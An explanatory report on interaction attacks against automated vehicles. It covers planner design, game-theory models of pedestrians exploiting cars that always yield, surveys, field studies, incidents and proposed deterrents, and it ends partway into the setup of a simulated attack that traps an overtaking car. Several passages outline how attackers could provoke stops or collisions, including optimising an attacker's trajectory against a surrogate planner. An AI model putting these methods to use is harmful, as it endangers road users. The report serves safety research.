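# Interaction attacks on connected and automated vehicles: how road users could exploit cautious trajectory planning

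## How an automated vehicle plans its motion and what an interaction attack is

In an interaction attack, the attacker deliberately manipulates an automated vehicle through their own movements on the road. An automated vehicle is driven by software, and it is also connected if it exchanges messages with other vehicles or roadside equipment. The attacker moves in a way that provokes a predictable response, such as a sudden stop, a surrendered right of way or a car stranded in the wrong lane. The vehicle's sensors and software work as intended, and the attacker doesn't tamper with them or with its messages. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb because the approaching car is certain to brake is carrying out a mild version of this attack. In an extreme version, someone programs a vehicle to lure another into a crash.

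### From the sensors to the brakes

*Rethinking Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning-Based Automated Driving Systems* (Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of driving software into perception, prediction, planning and control. An automated car uses all four when, for example, it is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 30 metres behind another car, and the car ahead brakes.

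The perception stage receives camera images and the returns from radar and lidar, a laser rangefinder. From these it builds a model of the surroundings, which might show a car in the same lane, 30 metres ahead and slowing. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), points out that self-driving cars also track each object from one moment to the next. The perception stage therefore passes on a short history of where the other car has been.

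Prediction combines those histories with the map and the state of any traffic lights to forecast the next few seconds. Hagedorn and colleagues write the forecast as P(Y | X, I), the probability of the future trajectories Y given the past states X and the scene information I. In practice, it is often a handful of sample trajectories, each with a probability. For the braking car, it might give a 60% chance of a full stop, 30% of a turn into a side street and 10% of brief braking followed by acceleration (the figures are invented).

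The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, receives the histories, the map, the forecast and the destination, and must return a single trajectory. If the car ahead keeps slowing by 3 metres per second every second and the automated car does not slow at all, the gap falls to 16.5 metres after three seconds and to zero after about four and a half. Many planners rule out any candidate trajectory that breaks a safety constraint, such as a minimum gap, the edge of the road or the hardest braking the tyres can deliver, and then choose among the rest for progress and comfort. In this case, the planner would probably choose moderate braking that starts at once. Control then turns that trajectory into commands for the brakes and steering.

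The plan covers several seconds, but the car follows only the first fraction of a second before it takes new measurements and repeats the cycle to revise the plan. If the driver ahead releases the brake, the forecast changes and the automated car stops slowing down. Mediocre forecasts are tolerable because the software keeps correcting them. But each new calculation also takes into account how nearby road users have moved, so somebody who wants to influence the car gets many chances.

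Sometimes no candidate trajectory meets the constraints, or the scene is too unclear for the software to rank the candidates. The vehicle then usually stops. Designers treat standing still as the safe default because a stationary car cannot run into anybody, although somebody can still run into it. Engineers call this conservatism, meaning a readiness to give up progress by braking, waiting or stopping to guard against unlikely events. Conservatism is desirable in a vehicle that shares the street with children, but most of the manipulation in the literature relies on it.

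The order of prediction and planning might also matter to an attacker. When an automated car predicts first and plans second, its forecast does not account for how other drivers will respond to its own next move. Hagedorn and colleagues call this ordering "inherently reactive" and favour interaction-aware prediction, which includes those responses. A reactive planner treats a car that cuts in much like an obstacle to avoid. An interaction-aware planner uses a model of how drivers usually respond, learned from traffic in which nearly all drivers were trying not to crash. Some newer vehicles replace the separate stages with a single neural network, but an outsider can still study how the vehicle moves in response to its surroundings.

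### The argument: a known reaction is one that others can trigger

The concern predates the term "interaction attack". The philosopher Patrick Lin wrote in 2016 that drivers who know how a robot car avoids crashes may be tempted to "game" it by cutting in front. Osório and Pinto (2019) quote him in *Information, uncertainty and the manipulability of artificial intelligence autonomous vehicles systems* and build a small economic model of the idea.

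In one model, a pedestrian steps out so late that somebody may get hurt. The car can protect its passengers and harm the pedestrian with probability 1 − p, or it can protect the pedestrian by leaving the road and harm the passengers with probability 1 − q. If harmed, the pedestrian suffers damage d_o and the passengers suffer damage d_i. A car that minimises total expected harm leaves the road whenever (1 − q)d_i is smaller than (1 − p)d_o. A malicious pedestrian puts a positive value u on hurting the passengers. If he knows that the inequality holds, he expects to gain (1 − q)u by stepping out, at no risk to himself because the car will leave the road.

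Under Osório and Pinto's conditions, the pedestrian must know the decision algorithm, and his estimates of the probabilities and damages must agree with the car's. These conditions are demanding, and the scenario, in which the car's algorithm compares one person's injuries with another's, is very different from the braking example above. In the ordinary case, someone who only wants the car to slow down doesn't have to estimate damages and needs to know only that the car brakes for people in its path.

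Paparusso, Fossa and Braghin, of the Politecnico di Milano, used the term "interaction attacks" in the title of a 2023 chapter, *Gaming the Driving System*. In *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the book that contains it, Fossa and Cheli summarise the idea as vehicles "intentionally designed to maliciously influence the driving behaviour of other CAVs" (connected and automated vehicles), which gives the attacker indirect control over them. *Interaction Attacks as Deceitful Connected and Automated Vehicle Behaviour* (Fossa, Paparusso and Braghin, 2024) gives the fuller argument, which is roughly as follows. A vehicle's control logic determines how it reacts to its circumstances, so someone who learns that logic can work out which circumstances produce which reaction. Those circumstances include the movements of other road users, who decide how they move. Another road user can therefore choose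 a reaction and then move in the way that causes it, and can string several such reactions together until the target vehicle is somewhere dangerous. The attack depends on the target's control system working as designed.

I find no gap in the logic, one might say, but a good deal hangs on the second step.

It is easy to predict that a car will brake for an obstacle, but difficult to predict how sharply and how soon it will brake, or what it will do next. An early error makes the later predictions less accurate, and this effect grows as the chain of reactions gets longer.

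Fossa and colleagues trace the idea to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1961 essay on learning machines, published in *Cybernetics*, Wiener imagines playing chess by post against a simple program. The program always gives the same reply to the same position, so a trick that works once "will always work under the same conditions", and a strong player soon wins every game.

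He then turns to a fight between a mongoose and a cobra. The mongoose makes a feint, a movement that suggests one intention while serving another. The snake strikes, the mongoose dodges and feints again, and the two fall into a rhythm. With each round the feints come a little earlier relative to the strikes, until the mongoose attacks in earnest at a moment when the cobra is stretched out and cannot move quickly. Wiener sees no reason to think the mongoose faster or more accurate. Its advantage is that it acts on a stretch of the fight's past, while the snake makes each dart by itself. (He adds that he does not guarantee his reading of what he saw.)

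The parallel with driving holds for timing and for the value of a longer memory, but it is weaker elsewhere. A cobra exposes itself by attacking, whereas an automated car mostly reacts by braking and giving way, so its attacker has to make that caution harmful. Wiener also writes that a machine that reviews its old games and adjusts its play loses its rigidity, so the old tricks eventually stop working.

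### Neighbouring attacks, and what it means to deceive a machine

Four better-known kinds of attack can produce the same swerve or stop by other means. Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor signals that match nothing on the road. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which false lidar returns make a nonexistent car appear ahead and cause needless braking. Altering a road sign leaves the sensor alone but causes the recognition software to misread the sign. Hacking breaks into the vehicle's electronics. In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024), Peri and Wool injected fake images of stop signs and red lights into the video stream between the camera and the driver-assistance software. False radio messages exploit vehicles that share what they perceive. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), fabricated data make a neighbouring car seem to change lane, so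 the receiving vehicle brakes hard.

In an interaction attack the neighbouring car really does change lane. A defence that looks for tampering will find none, because there is none.

Fossa and colleagues use the word "deceive" throughout, but they do not want to credit a car with beliefs. On their account, an outside agent deceives a machine by intentionally making the data it works from diverge from the actual state of affairs, when no malfunction explains the difference. By contrast, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, defines strategic deception as an attempt to cause a false belief, which only applies to something that can believe. Fossa and colleagues' definition is attractive because an engineer could check it by comparing the vehicle's logs with the road.

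Spoofing and camouflage both pass that check easily. In a case study in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a camouflage attack made a car appear 0.42, then 0.77, then 1.16 metres from its true position over three camera frames. The automated vehicle's software detected the car as drifting towards the vehicle's path, and the planner cancelled an overtaking manoeuvre.

But if the other car had really drifted 1.16 metres, the automated vehicle would have measured the drift correctly and could still have given up the manoeuvre. Its measurements of position and speed would have been right, so the divergence has to be somewhere else.

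The vehicle's forecast is the obvious candidate, since it seems to turn out wrong when an attacker drifts as if to change lane and then does not. This is a feint in the ordinary sense, but it fits the definition poorly because a forecast is about something that has not happened yet. The forecast may not even be wrong. If the software gave the attacker's actual manoeuvre a one-in-twenty chance, the manoeuvre does not contradict the forecast, and the fault lies in the probabilities, which suit an honest driver rather than an attacker.

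Fossa and colleagues offer another candidate, the presupposition that other vehicles are trying to reach their destinations without a collision. This is false of the attacker, but the designers built the presupposition in before the attacker appeared, and the vehicle may not store it as data that someone could check against the facts.

Their own simulation of an attack on an overtaking vehicle is even harder to fit to the definition. The target does not forecast what the attacker will do. It speeds up and slows down on a fixed timetable until it has room to return to its lane, and the attacker succeeds by anticipating that timetable. The attacker outmanoeuvres the target, but it is difficult to identify any false data in the target's possession. The same is true of the car that stops for a pedestrian who really is in the road.

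It seems better, then, to treat indirect control as the core of an interaction attack and deception as one common way of gaining it. Fossa and colleagues recommend technical measures that reduce divergences between a system's data and reality, but these cannot help where the data are already accurate. They are more convincing when they argue that deception in the moral sense occurs between people, with attackers who send out a vehicle for a hidden purpose deceiving the builders and passengers who expected ordinary traffic.

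The same difficulty affects "target conditioning", the label Fossa and colleagues borrow for interaction attacks. *The Deceitful Connected and Autonomous Vehicle* (Nikitas, Parkinson and Vallati, 2022) introduced the "deceitful" vehicle, which works against routing and control functions for selfish or malicious purposes. The paper sorts this vehicle's conduct into eight behaviours, including camouflage, overloading and substitution, and illustrates them mostly with network attacks such as flooding and session hijacking. In target conditioning, repetition leads the recipient of the data to expect a normal course of action while the deceiver prepares a different one. The mongoose fits that description, but a single well-timed feint does not, and neither does an attack on a planner that keeps no memory of earlier encounters.

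### Who might do it, and what they would need

Strictly, the definition from Milan covers only vehicles that attack other vehicles. Fossa and colleagues treat pedestrians and cyclists who exploit a cautious car as "a slightly different issue", because these people want to go first, wish the passengers no harm, and manipulate the car only for a moment. They allow that this could be a first step towards longer schemes. From here on, this report uses the term more broadly, to include anyone who deliberately influences an automated vehicle's behaviour through their own movement, whether walking, cycling or driving. The planner receives much the same input from all of them, a record of positions and speeds that doesn't include their motives. Osório and Pinto see this difficulty of telling good intentions from bad as the root of the problem.

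The person taking advantage needs the least. He has to be confident that the car will yield, and he has to leave it enough room to stop. At 20 metres per second, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs almost 29 metres, even if it reacts instantly. A prankster needs the same knowledge and some spare time, since part of his pleasure may be in repeating the prank. Osório and Pinto list pleasure, personal benefit and damage to others among the motives of their malicious pedestrian.

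A robber would have to know whether the vehicle waits, reverses, finds a way round or calls a remote operator after it first stops, and he would have to be there in person, in front of its cameras. Causing a crash is harder. Braking alone seldom hurts anyone, so a saboteur must predict where the target will be several seconds ahead and what else will be on that stretch of road. He may also have to risk his own body or car.

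A vehicle built for attacks could use a computer to make that prediction. Researchers already do something close to this to find weaknesses in planners and train safer ones. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), an attack is a list of accelerations and steering angles for one attacking vehicle, with one pair for each time step. An optimiser adjusts the list so that the attacker and its target reach the same point at the same time, while keeping the attacker on the road, clear of other traffic and within realistic limits of steering and acceleration. To predict the target's reactions, it uses a surrogate model that imitates the target's planner. The mix of attack types differed between the two planners in the study, which suggests that what an attacker learns about one vehicle may only partly apply to another.

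How much inside knowledge an attacker needs is less settled. *DTP-Attack* (2026) presents an attack on trajectory prediction that needs no access to the model's internal workings. This reduces what an attacker must know, but a stranger on the street still has less information than a researcher who can query the model, because the stranger can only see how the car moves.

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, 2026) presents an attack framework in which a physically plausible vehicle, with a camera and a changeable display on its rear, diverts an automated vehicle from its route. The display works on the target's vision, so this is not a pure interaction attack. But a pure one would face the same central difficulty of maintaining its influence through changes of viewpoint, light and traffic while the target keeps replanning.

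## Road users who take advantage of a car that always yields

The simplest way to exploit an automated car is to make it stop once and then go ahead of it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this situation as a game of chicken.

### The crossing game

In the classic game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball replaces them with a pedestrian at a crossing without traffic lights and the driver of an approaching car. The pedestrian can step out or wait, and the driver can yield or keep going. Crossing at once saves the pedestrian a wait or a detour, while yielding delays the driver by a few seconds. Both would much rather lose time than collide.

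The table gives invented payoffs for the four outcomes, with the pedestrian's first in each cell.

| | Driver yields | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | 10, −5 | −1,000,000, −50,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone. This game has two equilibria in which neither side chooses at random. In one, the pedestrian steps out and the driver yields, and in the other, the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps going. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium a town settles into, but custom can. In UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, Millard-Ball points out that American law gives pedestrians priority at crosswalks and that the police almost never enforce it. Pedestrians in Manhattan often insist on their priority, and drivers expect them to, but in many other places pedestrians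 let the car go first.

Even when drivers have good reason to brake, a pedestrian can't be sure that a particular driver will, because the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. Millard-Ball therefore describes crossing the road as an instant calculation of the odds of survival. For illustration, suppose that crossing now is worth 10 units and being hit is a loss of 1,000,000. If p is the chance of being hit, stepping out is worth 10 − 1,000,000p and waiting is worth 0, so the pedestrian steps out only if p is below 1 in 100,000.

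Suppose a pedestrian values crossing without waiting at 10 and the harm of being hit at 1,000,000. If a human driver fails to stop once in 1,000 times, the expected loss is 1,000, so stepping out is worth 10 − 1,000, or −990, and the pedestrian waits. If an automated car fails to stop once in 10 million times, the expected loss falls to 0.1, so stepping out is worth 9.9 and the pedestrian steps out, even though the benefit of crossing and the harm of being hit are unchanged.

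Near-certain braking removes the outcome in the top right corner of the table. Pedestrians then stop following the custom of waiting while cars keep going, because anyone who breaks it gains 10 units instead of risking death. The car's passengers can't restore the custom by refusing to yield, since they aren't driving.

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary for planners, extends the argument from pedestrians to cyclists who ride in the middle of the lane and automated cars that cut in front of one another, each relying on the other to brake. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to a drive among crowds of unsupervised five-year-olds.

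Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three possible outcomes. Pedestrians might take over city centres, with cars dropping their passengers at the edge. Governments might restrain pedestrians with fences and fines, and shift liability onto those who step into the road. Or people might go on driving themselves, because a car that always yields is too slow to be worth the free time it gives them.

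### Where the game is too simple

The 1 in 10 million risk above is an assumption, and no braking system is perfect. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Pedestrians act on the risk they believe they face, so someone who remembers that crash and puts the risk at 1 in 50,000 will still wait (10 − 20 = −10). People also differ in how much they want to cross. Someone about to miss a train might value crossing now at 50 units and accept a risk of up to 1 in 20,000. Because of these differences, pedestrians' habits would change gradually as confidence in the cars grew.

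Stopping distance sets a harder limit. Millard-Ball's pedestrians can cross with impunity only if sight lines and speeds leave the car room to brake. With the same braking as in the earlier example, plus half a second to react, the car needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h, 21 metres from 50 km/h and almost 70 metres from 100 km/h. Even a car that always yields cannot stop in time for someone who steps out closer than that. Stepping out in front of a slow car in a city street is therefore a fairly safe way to save time, but doing the same on a fast road is likely to be fatal.

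The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* highlights an assumption that Millard-Ball acknowledges, that pedestrians can recognise an automated car. If they can't, they have to act on the average risk across all cars. With the failure rates used above, that average drops below 1 in 100,000 only once more than 99% of cars are automated. If human drivers failed just once in 50,000 times, about half would be enough. Recognition matters a great deal in both cases. In 2016 The Observer reported that the first self-driving cars would be unmarked so that other drivers wouldn't try to bully them, but people would soon learn to recognise a purpose-built robotaxi with no steering wheel.

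Habit and courtesy are harder to quantify. *D5.5 UoG Pedestrian Interaction*, from the transport research organisation TRL, reports on a British trial in which small automated passenger vehicles shared a path beside the Thames with pedestrians. When no vehicle was around, pedestrians spread across the middle of the path. When one passed, they tended to keep to the river side or move over to it, which TRL counts as yielding. The crossing game predicts the opposite, but moving half a metre aside takes almost no effort, and TRL cautions that the setting, the type and speed of vehicle, and growing familiarity could all change behaviour.

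### Sequential chicken

Millard-Ball's players decide only once, but in a real encounter road users have several seconds to watch each other and adjust. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) built a model of that process, called sequential chicken, in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*. Soni and Fox (2026) explain the model in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*.

The model divides the car's path and the pedestrian's path into boxes, counted down to the point where the paths cross. Each turn, both players simultaneously choose SLOW, which moves them one box, or FAST, which moves them two. If they reach the crossing point together, each suffers a penalty, U_crash. Payoffs are in seconds, so U_crash is the time a player would give up to avoid the collision.

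Write v(y, x, t) for the pair of expected results when the car is y boxes away, the pedestrian is x boxes away and the turn is t. Each turn is a small two-by-two game. Its four outcomes are the positions that the players could reach next, when the car moves a boxes and the pedestrian moves b boxes:

v(y, x, t) = value of the game with outcomes v(y − a, x − b, t + 1), where a and b are each 1 (SLOW) or 2 (FAST)

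"Value" here means each player's expected payoff at the Nash equilibrium of that small game. The game is solved by working backwards from the crossing point. When the two players are level and have one useful decision left, they collide if both go FAST or if both go SLOW, because the model has no option to stop completely. They avoid a collision only by choosing differently, and without communication each can do little better than toss a coin. If a collision counts as a loss of 100 seconds and giving way as a loss of one, being level at that point is worth about −50 seconds to each player. A player who foresees this has a reason to give way earlier.

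In the full solution, the probability of yielding on a given turn is small when the players are far apart and rises towards one half as they approach each other. The contest ends as soon as one goes SLOW while the other goes FAST, and the faster one passes first. The car must always keep some chance, however small, of not yielding. If that chance falls to zero, the pedestrian's best reply is to go FAST every time, and the car can end up stuck while people keep crossing in front of it. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

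The first experiments did not use a car. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) tested the model on human players, and further laboratory and virtual-reality studies followed. The model fitted people's behaviour, but it implied that they cared much less about avoiding a collision than anyone would in traffic. Either the settings were too artificial, or people were reacting to something milder than a collision, such as a vehicle coming uncomfortably close.

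Soni and Fox carried out the first test with a real automated vehicle, a small one-passenger machine limited to 0.2 metres per second. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times. To match the vehicle's low speed, they had to walk with one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking pace. The sequential chicken model set the vehicle's speed, with U_crash at 100 seconds. A passenger held a switch that cut the power if released.

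Of 5,773 recorded data points, 572 involved a real conflict over who would go first. The pedestrian won 57% of these and the vehicle 43%. This split is a poor guide to who would win outdoors, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian's win and further away after a loss, which pushes the result towards even. The shape of the yielding curve is more informative and is close to what the model predicts, with almost nobody having yielded by four metres from the meeting point and almost everybody by the end.

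The best-fitting U_crash was three seconds, which is far too low for a serious collision, so the participants can't have been weighing one. Soni and Fox suggest that they wanted to keep the vehicle out of their personal space and trusted the passenger to intervene. The passenger had to make an emergency stop three times. The participants involved later said that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the safety switch. The sample is very small, but these participants behaved as Millard-Ball's pedestrian does when the vehicle is certain to stop.

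### What people say they would do

In the best-known survey, *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) gave 495 people in China and 503 in South Korea a questionnaire on 11 kinds of aggressive driving. Each participant read a series of traffic scenes. In one, a slow car blocks the middle lane, and participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to overtake it on the right. Some participants read that a human was driving the other car, and others read that it was automated. Nobody answered both versions, so participants could not adjust one answer to match or differ from the other for the sake of appearances.

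People reported a greater intention to bully the automated car. Men reported more aggression than women, younger people more than older people, and Chinese participants more than Korean ones. Dislike of the technology explains little of the intention to bully. In *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, slides for a 2022 talk, Liu gives a correlation of only −0.087 between people's attitude to automated vehicles and their intention to bully them. He suspects that bullying a machine seems less risky and less wrong.

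*Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, a follow-up by Liu, Zhai and Li, tested whether people judge aggression toward an automated car less harshly than aggression toward a human driver. They showed 956 people the same video of a car braking suddenly and repeatedly in front of another. They told some viewers that a human was driving the car behind and others that it was automated. Viewers judged the aggression less harshly when the car behind was automated, but only if the questions reminded them who or what was driving it.

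Other surveys found less evidence that drivers would take advantage of automated cars. When Liu and a colleague asked about ordinary politeness, such as keeping a fair distance from the car ahead, participants intended to treat automated and human-driven cars alike. Liu also cites a survey of 600 drivers in the UK and Hong Kong by Priscilla Wong of University College London. Her respondents expected to react to both kinds of car in the same way, except that they were more likely to keep driving when facing an automated vehicle because they thought they had the right of way.

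These answers are all about imagined situations, and probably few of the respondents had encountered a driverless car. They support the claim that some drivers feel freer to push in front of a driverless car, but they don't establish how many would do it in real traffic.

### What people do on the road

In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) studied how people behave when they believe a car has no driver. They fitted an ordinary car with a fake laser scanner and "Driverless Vehicle" stickers, and hid its driver in a costume that looked like a car seat. Interviews suggested that the disguise worked. In five studies in three countries over four years, they recorded ten cases of what they call griefing, ranging from playful to aggressive. The word comes from online gaming, where it means deliberate harassment that uses a game's mechanics in unintended ways.

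The small count of ten cases in four years doesn't give a rate, and it leaves out everyone who walked in front of the car a little earlier than they otherwise would have. Only a comparison with human-driven cars can reveal this subtler behaviour.

Liu reports that in a 2022 field experiment by Soni, Reddy and colleagues, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car disguised as an automated one than in front of a human-driven car. They also left less space after overtaking the disguised car.

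The largest comparison so far uses recordings made by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 25,906 short traffic scenes and found 706 cases in which a human driver moved into the lane just ahead of the Waymo car, and 3,172 in which one moved in ahead of a nearby human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the human drivers. Speed might have explained part of the difference, but the gaps were similar, at 7.51 and 9.25 metres, when the car being cut off was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

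The two-metre difference is real, but it is weaker evidence of exploitation than it first appears. Gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of the Waymo car (9.1% of cases) than in front of human drivers (14.4%). If drivers were using the car's caution to barge in, one would expect these gaps to be more common in front of it. The cars that cut in were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than human-driven cars. Alhuraish and colleagues take this to mean that drivers expected the automated car to accommodate them. But a car that enters a lane faster than the vehicle behind it is pulling away, so a short gap is already growing and imposes less on that vehicle.

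Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge other explanations. Drivers may have learned, correctly, that the car brakes smoothly, and adjusted without meaning to take advantage of it. The Waymo car also leaves more space ahead of it than most people do, which by itself changes who cuts in and where. The dataset dates from 2021 or earlier, so it doesn't show how drivers treat robotaxis now that they pass them every day.

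One recommendation is that automated cars keep at least two metres of extra buffer beside neighbouring lanes. If larger gaps are part of the reason drivers move in, the extra buffer could encourage more of the behaviour it is meant to allow for.

### Incidents on the street

In September 2026 a video spread online of a man getting in the way of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. According to Carscoops' *PSA*, the man hid behind a pole, jumped into the street in front of the car, ran alongside it when it stopped and crossed in front of it again. He made two more attempts, staying off the road on the last, and the car stopped every time. The driver of a Jeep stuck behind it changed lanes to get past. A Chinese news site, 深圳新闻网 (2026), reports in *美国男子伸脚、跳跃 反复逼停无人驾驶出租车* that the incident happened in Austin, Texas, and that the car ended up stationary in the middle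 of the road with its hazard lights on.

Hiding behind a pole shortens the distance at which the car can first detect a person, so this man's safety depended on the stopping distances above as well as on the software. The Jeep shows that a prank can also harm other people on the road. Liu cites figures in which rear-end collisions make up more than 60% of crashes involving automated vehicles, compared with 14% for conventional cars. Pranks didn't cause those collisions, but they do make cars stop when the driver behind isn't expecting it.

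People have been taking advantage of cautious self-driving cars for years. Herger (2026) recalls in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* that Kyle Vogt, the founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, had a series of videos of people jumping in front of its cars. Stern reports in *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* that police recorded more than 20 incidents in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was testing. Most of what he lists is violence, such as thrown rocks, a punctured tyre and a pointed gun. Only the drivers who swerved towards Waymo's cars were using their own movement to provoke a reaction.

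Blocking a car that always yields is worse when there is a passenger inside. In autumn 2024, a woman in San Francisco posted a video of two men who stood in front of her Waymo and asked for her phone number while the car stayed still. A human taxi driver could have reversed, shouted or edged forward. In a car without pedals or a steering wheel, the passenger can't take over.

These incidents don't show how often people exploit the cars' caution. Videos of them spread because they are strange or infuriating, while nobody films the thousands of pedestrians who wait. If a fleet met a million pedestrians a week and one in a million played games with the car, there would be a new incident to report every week, even though almost nobody behaves this way. Videos also miss minor exploitation, such as a pedestrian stepping out two seconds early and getting across, because it is dull to watch. The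 incidents do establish that people can stop these cars at will, that some do it repeatedly for fun, and that a passenger can be trapped as a result. Only the operators could work out how often this happens, because they have the recordings and know how many people their cars meet.

### Making it cost something

In the example above, stepping out is worthwhile because the road user gains 10 units with almost no expected loss. Each proposed remedy either restores a loss or removes the opportunity.

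Driving more assertively is the most direct way for a car to discourage road users from taking advantage of it. At the end of 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had been making its cars more assertive in traffic. That can help at a merge, where a car that moves off promptly gives others less time to push in. It helps much less with a pedestrian who is already in the road, because the car could deter them only with the risk of a collision. The sequential chicken model requires that risk, in the form of a small but real probability that the car won't stop.

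A manufacturer would find that probability very hard to defend in court. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, notes that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, which gives them a strong reason to avoid any contact with pedestrians. Soni and Fox propose a gentler version in which the car comes close enough to be unpleasant without touching anyone. Their three-second result suggests that people respond to this, but it would also frighten pedestrians who had made an honest mistake.

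Intimidation may also wear off as people learn that the car doesn't follow through. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes experiments in which people repeatedly encountered a simulated car programmed to make human drivers slow down. By the final encounter, online participants were significantly more likely to pass the car instead of yielding than they had been at the start. In-person drivers learned to anticipate the car and avoid it.

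Fines work differently, by adding an expected loss to stepping out. If a fine hurts as much as losing 1,000 units and the police catch one offender in 200, the expected loss is 5 units and the pedestrian still gains by stepping out. If they catch one in 50, the expected loss is 20 units and the pedestrian waits. Enforcement therefore matters as much as the size of the fine, and the car's cameras could help with it because they already record every encounter. Drivers are fairly easy to trace by their number plates, but finding a pedestrian would probably take face recognition or a public appeal, which seems excessive for crossing the road too soon. Such methods are easier to justify for the man in Austin, whom viewers of the video wanted the police to pursue.

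It is also unclear what offence a pedestrian commits by exploiting a car that always yields. Millard-Ball mentions stricter enforcement against jaywalking as one option. California has instead relaxed enforcement. Since 2023, its police may stop a jaywalker only when there is an immediate danger of a collision, which is harder to show if the car brakes reliably. A law against deliberately obstructing a vehicle would fit better, but it would require proving intent from a few seconds of walking.

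Street design can prevent exploitation without anyone having to judge a pedestrian's intent. A fence between the pavement and the road stops everyone, from pranksters and hurried commuters to an old man who wants to reach the shop opposite. Millard-Ball's alternative is to accept the pedestrians' advantage, give them the central streets and move drop-off points to the edge of the district. Exploitation then becomes harmless because cars are no longer expected to get through quickly, which suits a shopping street but would defeat the purpose of a main road.

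The most ingenious proposal comes from Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader commits to a policy and a follower then makes the best of it. Here the car leads. Call its policy π, the human's best response M(π), and the results for car and human V_A and V_B. The car looks for the policy that

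maximises V_A(π, M(π)) while keeping V_B(π, M(π)) ≤ θ.

θ is the maximum reward the human can get while being punished. A low limit hurts the bully, and the maximisation minimises the car's own loss from imposing it. Without the limit, the formula gives the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium, under which the car would have bullied the human every time in the experiment below.

Cooper and colleagues used an online game about a one-lane bridge to test a self-driving car that punishes people who bully it. A human and a virtual self-driving car start at opposite ends, and whichever begins closer has the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds, earning 13 cents a round minus one cent for every two seconds they took. In a control group of 18, the car was always cautious and backed off the bridge if the human drove onto it. For another 37 participants, the car began each game the same way, but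 after a round in which the human bullied it, it punished them in the next round by driving onto the bridge and lingering there for 18 seconds, with θ set at two cents, honking throughout. If the human then stopped bullying it, the car went back to being cooperative.

About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car, even though doing so would have earned them money. Among the rest, most of those who met the punishing car gave up after a few rounds, while the control group went on bullying far longer. One control participant explained that "since the other car was completely submissive", they did whatever suited them. Only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the group that faced punishment. The horn may have contributed. Cooper and colleagues didn't test the policy without it in the main experiment, but participants' comments mostly mentioned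 the lost money.

The bridge game is the clearest evidence that people bully a submissive car because they gain from it and stop when they no longer do. The remedy would be harder to apply on real roads. Each participant met the same car 20 times in a row and the car could always identify them, whereas most encounters in a city are between strangers. A fleet would have to recognise bullies and share the information among its cars, which would raise the same privacy problems as video enforcement. Blocking the road doesn't work on a pedestrian who has already crossed. On a real bridge, it would also delay the car's own passenger and everyone queuing behind, and people could provoke the car deliberately to cause a traffic jam.

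## A simulated attack on an overtaking vehicle

Fossa and colleagues simulated an attacker who wants to cause a crash, whereas people who step out in front of a cautious car usually want to save a few seconds. Two automated vehicles, A and B, drive in the same direction on a straight road with one lane each way. B is faster and moves into the oncoming lane to pass. A then matches B's speed, leaving B no room to return to its own lane in front of A or behind it. B is still in the oncoming lane when a third vehicle arrives.

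Human drivers are sometimes accused of the same behaviour, and in a case published by The National Archives, an English court had to decide whether a driver had sped up or slowed down to stop another driver from pulling back into her lane. The Highway Code tells drivers to keep a steady course and speed while being overtaken. The Hong Kong Transport Department advises an overtaking driver to drop back and return behind the other vehicle if it speeds up, but an attacker can prevent this by slowing down at the same time.

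### How the simulated vehicles move

Both vehicles follow a single-track model, often called a bicycle model because it treats each pair of wheels as one wheel. Four numbers describe a vehicle at any moment: its position along the road x, its sideways position y, its heading ψ and its speed v. The controls are the steering angle δ and the acceleration a. Time advances in steps of Δt = 0.01 seconds, counted by k:

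x(k + 1) = x(k) + v(k) cos ψ(k) Δt

y(k + 1) = y(k) + v(k) sin ψ(k) Δt

ψ(k + 1) = ψ(k) + (v(k) / L) tan δ(k) Δt

v(k + 1) = v(k) + a(k) Δt

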